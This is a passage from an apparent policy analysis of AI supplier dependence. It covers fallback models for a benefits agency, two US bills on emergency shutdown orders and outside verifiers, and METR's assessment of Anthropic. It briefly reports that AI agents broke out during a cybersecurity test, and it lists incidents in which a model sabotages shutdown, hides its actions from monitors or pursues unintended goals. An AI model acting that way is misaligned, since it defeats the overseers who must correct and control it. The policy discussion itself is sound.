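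The state also decides when to accept a new version and when to return to an old one. Wei and Shu add that allied forces would need compatible rules, logs and approval procedures, but not the same model.

The benefits agency would keep the payment limits and the conditions for human review in its own software. Either model would fill in the same form for each claim, giving a proposed outcome, a reason and the passage in the doctor's letter that supports it.

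Wei and Shu derive this untested design from their own system, whose inner workings they keep secret, so outsiders cannot check how well it performs. A common format can also hide differences in accuracy, since two models may both report 80 per cent confidence in a refusal when one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent.

The US government applies a similar principle to itself. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs national-security bodies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control over their systems. The United States can find several suppliers at home. A dependent state that uses two American suppliers is protected if one goes bankrupt, but a single US government order could apply to both.

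Banks already have to plan for the loss of a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for outside computing services that support critical or important functions. Firms must test the plans, identify alternatives and secure a transition period in which the supplier continues the service. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks and insurers to plan for a "stressed exit", for instance after a supplier becomes insolvent.

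These rules do not cover a benefits agency, but it could copy them with one change. After an export ban, a supplier cannot grant a transition period without breaking its own country's law. The plan therefore has to work without the supplier's help, so the alternative must already be installed.

### The day after a withdrawal

Suppose the benefits agency has stored an open-weight model at the national computing centre as a backup and keeps its rules in its own software. When the foreign model stops responding, the software sends new claims to the backup. Payments continue under the existing limits, while the eight officials examine every proposed refusal by hand.

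The officials can just keep up if the substitute proposes to refuse 8 per cent of claims. If it proposes to refuse 12 per cent, they have 288 a day to examine, and the backlog grows by 88 a day. That is far better than having no substitute, but the agency should know the figure beforehand. Large payments that normally need approval would have to wait, or be made first and checked afterwards.

The agency can check whether the substitute makes the same decisions as the first model by running both on the same 2,000 past claims. Suppose each model refuses 160 claims, and 120 of those refusals coincide. The models would have the same refusal rate and agree on 96 per cent of claims, but switching to the substitute would still change who gets paid. Of the 160 people the first model would refuse, 40 would now receive a payment, and 40 other people would lose one.

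| | Substitute refuses | Substitute pays |
|---|---|---|
| Current model refuses | 120 | 40 |
| Current model pays | 40 | 1,800 |

Examiners should then decide the 80 disputed claims without knowing which model proposed which decision. One examiner deciding 25 claims a day would need just over three days. If the examiners agree with the current model on 44 claims and with the substitute on 36, chance could easily explain the difference. A split of 55 to 25 would be strong evidence that the substitute is worse. The agency should also look for patterns in the disputed claims. For example, if 30 of the 40 people whom only the substitute refuses sent handwritten letters, the agency could send all claims with handwritten letters to officials after a switch.

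The models can both be wrong about the same claim, so examiners also need to check a sample of the claims on which the models agree. The agency would have to repeat the comparison whenever either model changed. It should also regularly run live claims through the substitute, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend for security-critical work, because comparing old claims would not reveal an expired password or a shortage of chips.

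### How much a state needs to own

Most policy writers favour managing dependence on foreign suppliers over seeking independence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call this "managed interdependence" in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. They argue that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, models and skilled staff, and that trying to may split markets, duplicate investment and leave expensive facilities underused. They advise governments to list their dependencies layer by layer, fix those they can, use several suppliers and require systems that can move between them.

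The Tony Blair Institute goes further in favour of access. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue that a country weakens its sovereignty if it cannot use the best systems, because it falls behind countries that can. They say governments must trade off control over technology, access to the best capability, and consistency between their policies. Song and colleagues still want enough domestic computing power to keep critical services such as health care running if foreign access fails.

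Both reports appeared before the June withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after it, reached a similar conclusion but put more emphasis on tested fallbacks. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would keep selling their products under managed interdependence, donate to Brookings. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings, and the cost of training leading models independently supports its main argument.

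The case for ownership is stronger for narrow tasks. *Project Greenhouse*, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, describes a model trained from scratch to reorder search results by relevance. Most of the work ran on a handful of chips, and the paper reports results competitive with models adapted from open-weight ones. It defines a model as fully open and sovereign only if others can rebuild it from public data, code and settings. Most adapted open-weight models fail that standard because the original developer has not published everything that went into them.

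The benefits agency might own a model like this to find the relevant passage in a doctor's letter. The Waterloo researchers did not attempt the harder task of judging whether the passage justifies a refusal. They expect early systems to combine components like theirs with a company's leading model.

Satellite navigation is the best-known precedent for ownership among allies. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Three other powers paid tens of billions of dollars in total for systems of their own: Europe for Galileo, China for BeiDou, and Russia for restoring GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances are never fully credible when one state controls something that everyone needs. They consider the problem worse for AI because the models belong to private companies,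 which also answer to shareholders and creditors.

A national AI model would need replacing sooner than Galileo's navigation signal, which will still be accurate enough in five years. Even a model that matches the best today will soon fall behind unless the state keeps paying for successors. The precedent therefore supports owning things that remain useful when models change, such as the machines, the decision rules and the test claims. The benefits agency could use the same 2,000 claims to judge every later substitute.

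## Public powers and outside examination of developers

The benefits agency can use its 2,000 test claims to measure how well a model sorts claims, but not to find out whether the model's developer controls its own agents or played down a danger before release. That would require access to the developer's records and staff. Only a government with jurisdiction over the developer could force it to withdraw a dangerous model. Two bills in the US Congress would create emergency powers to do this, and their use would also affect foreign users of American models.

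### Two bills on emergency orders

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require the largest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users or shut a model down. Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face intrusion in support of this bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* would combine emergency orders with outside examination of developers.

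| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with a new under secretary for AI security |
| Required finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Possible order | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Suspension or restriction of development, release or internal use |
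| Duration | No time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |
| Developer's remedies | Reconsideration by the department, and review by a federal appeals court | Hearing on a provisional order, and court review of a final one |
| Highest civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The Kill Switch Act mostly concerns harm or misconduct that has already happened. It covers incidents in which a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. It also covers incidents in which a model sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitoring system or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results.

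The emergency power does not cover events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the power would not have applied. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents broke out. The exclusion could matter a great deal, because nearly all the incidents in Bouke's audit came from tests and training.

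Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act before any harm occurs. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight (for example, in a cyberattack or theft), or evading human control.

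The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so a Secretary could claim the power over a model that poses no immediate danger, though courts might read "imminent" more strictly.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and could do so without warning if the danger left no time to give one. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. At that stage, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. The June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, so a provisional order of the same length would end before a court could review whether the evidence supported it.

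A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis, and a federal court in Washington could set the order aside. The Secretary must lift any order once the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the President, from limiting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue if one tried. That might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because Lutnick relied on export-control law and a future Secretary could do the same without citing catastrophic risk.

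Neither bill has become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, and no action since the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. In November, Pistillo and colleagues still described both bills as proposals. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

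### Auditors and licensed verifiers

An emergency power is of little use to a government that does not know what is happening inside a developer. The June directive followed a report from one of Anthropic's investors, which is not a reliable way to learn of a danger. The FRONTIER Act would therefore require developers to report incidents and allow outsiders to examine them.

The bill would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The bill does not define loss of control, but if the Australian portal case counted as one, the rule would have cut OpenAI's delay in disclosing it from 44 days to three. It would not have made the company notice the incident any sooner. The confidential report would have gone to the US government, which would not have had to tell Australia.

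Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough.

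Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that fails a weapons test, but the test is too easy. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance, while a verifier should object to the test. The verifier's standard is hard to apply, though, because it requires deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on every test result but value the benefits differently.

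Verifiers would report at least every six months and cover models that a developer uses only internally. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The verifiers' independence is less secure. Each developer would choose its own verifier, much as companies choose their financial auditors, and a strict verifier might lose clients. The FRONTIER Act counters this with rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected. But the Act also gives verifiers immunity from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

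States have taken up similar ideas. California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, and Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. It does not list SB 813, but the Act would also bar states from requiring developers to undergo verification.

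The sponsors want one federal system instead of several overlapping ones. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called an earlier draft of the bill "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it blocked state laws. Their objection is strongest if the federal duties take effect late. Verification would become mandatory only a year after the government licensed the first available verifier, and the licensing rules alone could take six months.

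US states would keep the right to set rules for their own AI purchases. A state benefits agency could therefore still require its supplier to accept an outside examination as a condition of the contract.

### Voluntary examination

Until such laws apply, much outside examination depends on developers' consent. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, though a company that broke it might be embarrassed.

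Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside the company. They could observe decisions being made, whereas an auditor may arrive months later. But they could come to depend on the company's goodwill, especially if it could end their access after a critical report. Their independence would therefore depend on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and what they may publish without permission.

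| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit in the FRONTIER Act | All information reasonably necessary for the audit | No financial interest between auditor and developer | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Licensed verifier in the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Government licence, but the developer chooses | Redacted report, with government review of disputed redactions | The same penalty, and referral for an emergency order |
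| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, by invitation | No payment from the developer | Anthropic could redact non-public information | None |
| White House accord | By agreement | External auditor | By agreement | None in law |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best available test of voluntary examination. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, though AI companies give it access to their models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

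METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace exactly doubled, this means it would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI.

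The main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

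According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people still control Anthropic's AI development and use AI mainly as a research assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role.

Access affected the findings. Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9 because it included unreleased models. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report is stronger evidence. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

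In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. This is some evidence that relying on companies for access has not stopped METR from criticising them.

Pistillo and colleagues object that most of the decisive evidence in the November assessment was redacted, and that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. METR agrees about the redactions and says that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. It accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

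The claim about the dropped check comes from Pistillo and colleagues, who cite METR's report but do not explain who dropped the check or why. The check might have tested Anthropic's own figure for the share of its research computing that goes to safety work. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which could gain business from compulsory examination, but that does not make their complaint wrong.

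Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

The risk of giving competitors a guide justifies withholding the evidence from them, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could read a verifier's unredacted report, and the verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access. Another expert could then check the reasoning without revealing it to competitors. A dependent state would still receive only the public version, because the bill gives foreign governments no right to see more.

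METR also had no power to make Anthropic act. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" due to AI, and the company had announced only that it might soon meet that threshold. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, from her reading of the report and the policy, that the company had already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, so the company still decided whether it had met its own threshold.

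Even a perfect examination of this kind would answer only some of the benefits agency's questions. METR studied the pace of research, and the proposed verifiers would study catastrophic risk. Neither would tell the agency if an overnight update had caused the model to misread handwritten letters.

### Protecting the people who depend on a model

An order to stop a dangerous model also stops everyone's work with it. If a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act suspended the benefits agency's only model for the full 45 days, the agency would lose about 32 working days and its backlog would reach roughly 70,000 claims. A final order could then extend the suspension by 90 days.

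There can still be a case for giving governments this power. Suppose a 45-day shutdown would cost users $2 billion and prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. Judged by expected cost alone, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 2 per cent. A narrower order that spares essential services might cost users $0.5 billion and remove 90 per cent of the danger. This order would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above about 0.6 per cent, and a full shutdown would be better only if the chance were above 15 per cent.

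The result also depends on whose losses count. If half the losses from a full shutdown fell on foreigners and the Secretary ignored that half, the shutdown would seem worthwhile at 1 per cent instead of 2. Neither bill requires the government to consult other countries or consider losses to users there.

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | No, though Congress receives a report | For final orders, with redactions |
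| Notice to users | The developer must notify them as far as practicable | None required |
| Stated conditions for lifting the order | None required | Required in every order |
| A user's own right to a hearing | None | None |
| Continuity for essential users | The department must consider backups and disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules | The Secretary may spare some users but does not have to |

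Each bill has safeguards that the other lacks. A customer would probably hear about an order sooner under the Kill Switch Act, but the FRONTIER Act would give them a better idea of when it might end. Combining the two sets of safeguards would be easy in theory. Guaranteeing continuity is harder, because someone has to decide in advance which users are essential and the developer has to be able to identify them. In June, Anthropic could not even separate foreign users from American ones.

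The Kill Switch Act requires regulators to consider measures including moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would have helped most customers in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed available. But it would not help if it had the same fault, or if the agency had never tested its claims on it.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to particular uses or categories of people. An order could stop a model from writing code for cyberattacks while benefits agencies kept using it. But the Secretary could also use this power to cut off foreigners and spare Americans. An allied government would want the text to rule that out, or at least to require consultation and an exemption for essential services, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate.

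Developers have reason to prefer a defined procedure to improvised orders, and Anthropic called for a transparent statutory process when it objected to the June directive. The FRONTIER Act is closer to such a process than the Kill Switch Act, which requires neither an expiry date nor written reasons for the developer. Developers could still object that they might lose 45 days of sales before a court heard their case.

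The Kill Switch Act also raises a civil liberties question. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as risking a violation of the law or of the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions. A journalist or campaign group could lose access, and the bill gives them no appeal. Both bills exempt much of what developers submit from freedom-of-information requests, which would make misuse of these powers harder to discover.

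Open-weight models would limit what either bill could achieve. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would probably not apply to a copy that a foreign benefits agency or a criminal group had already downloaded.
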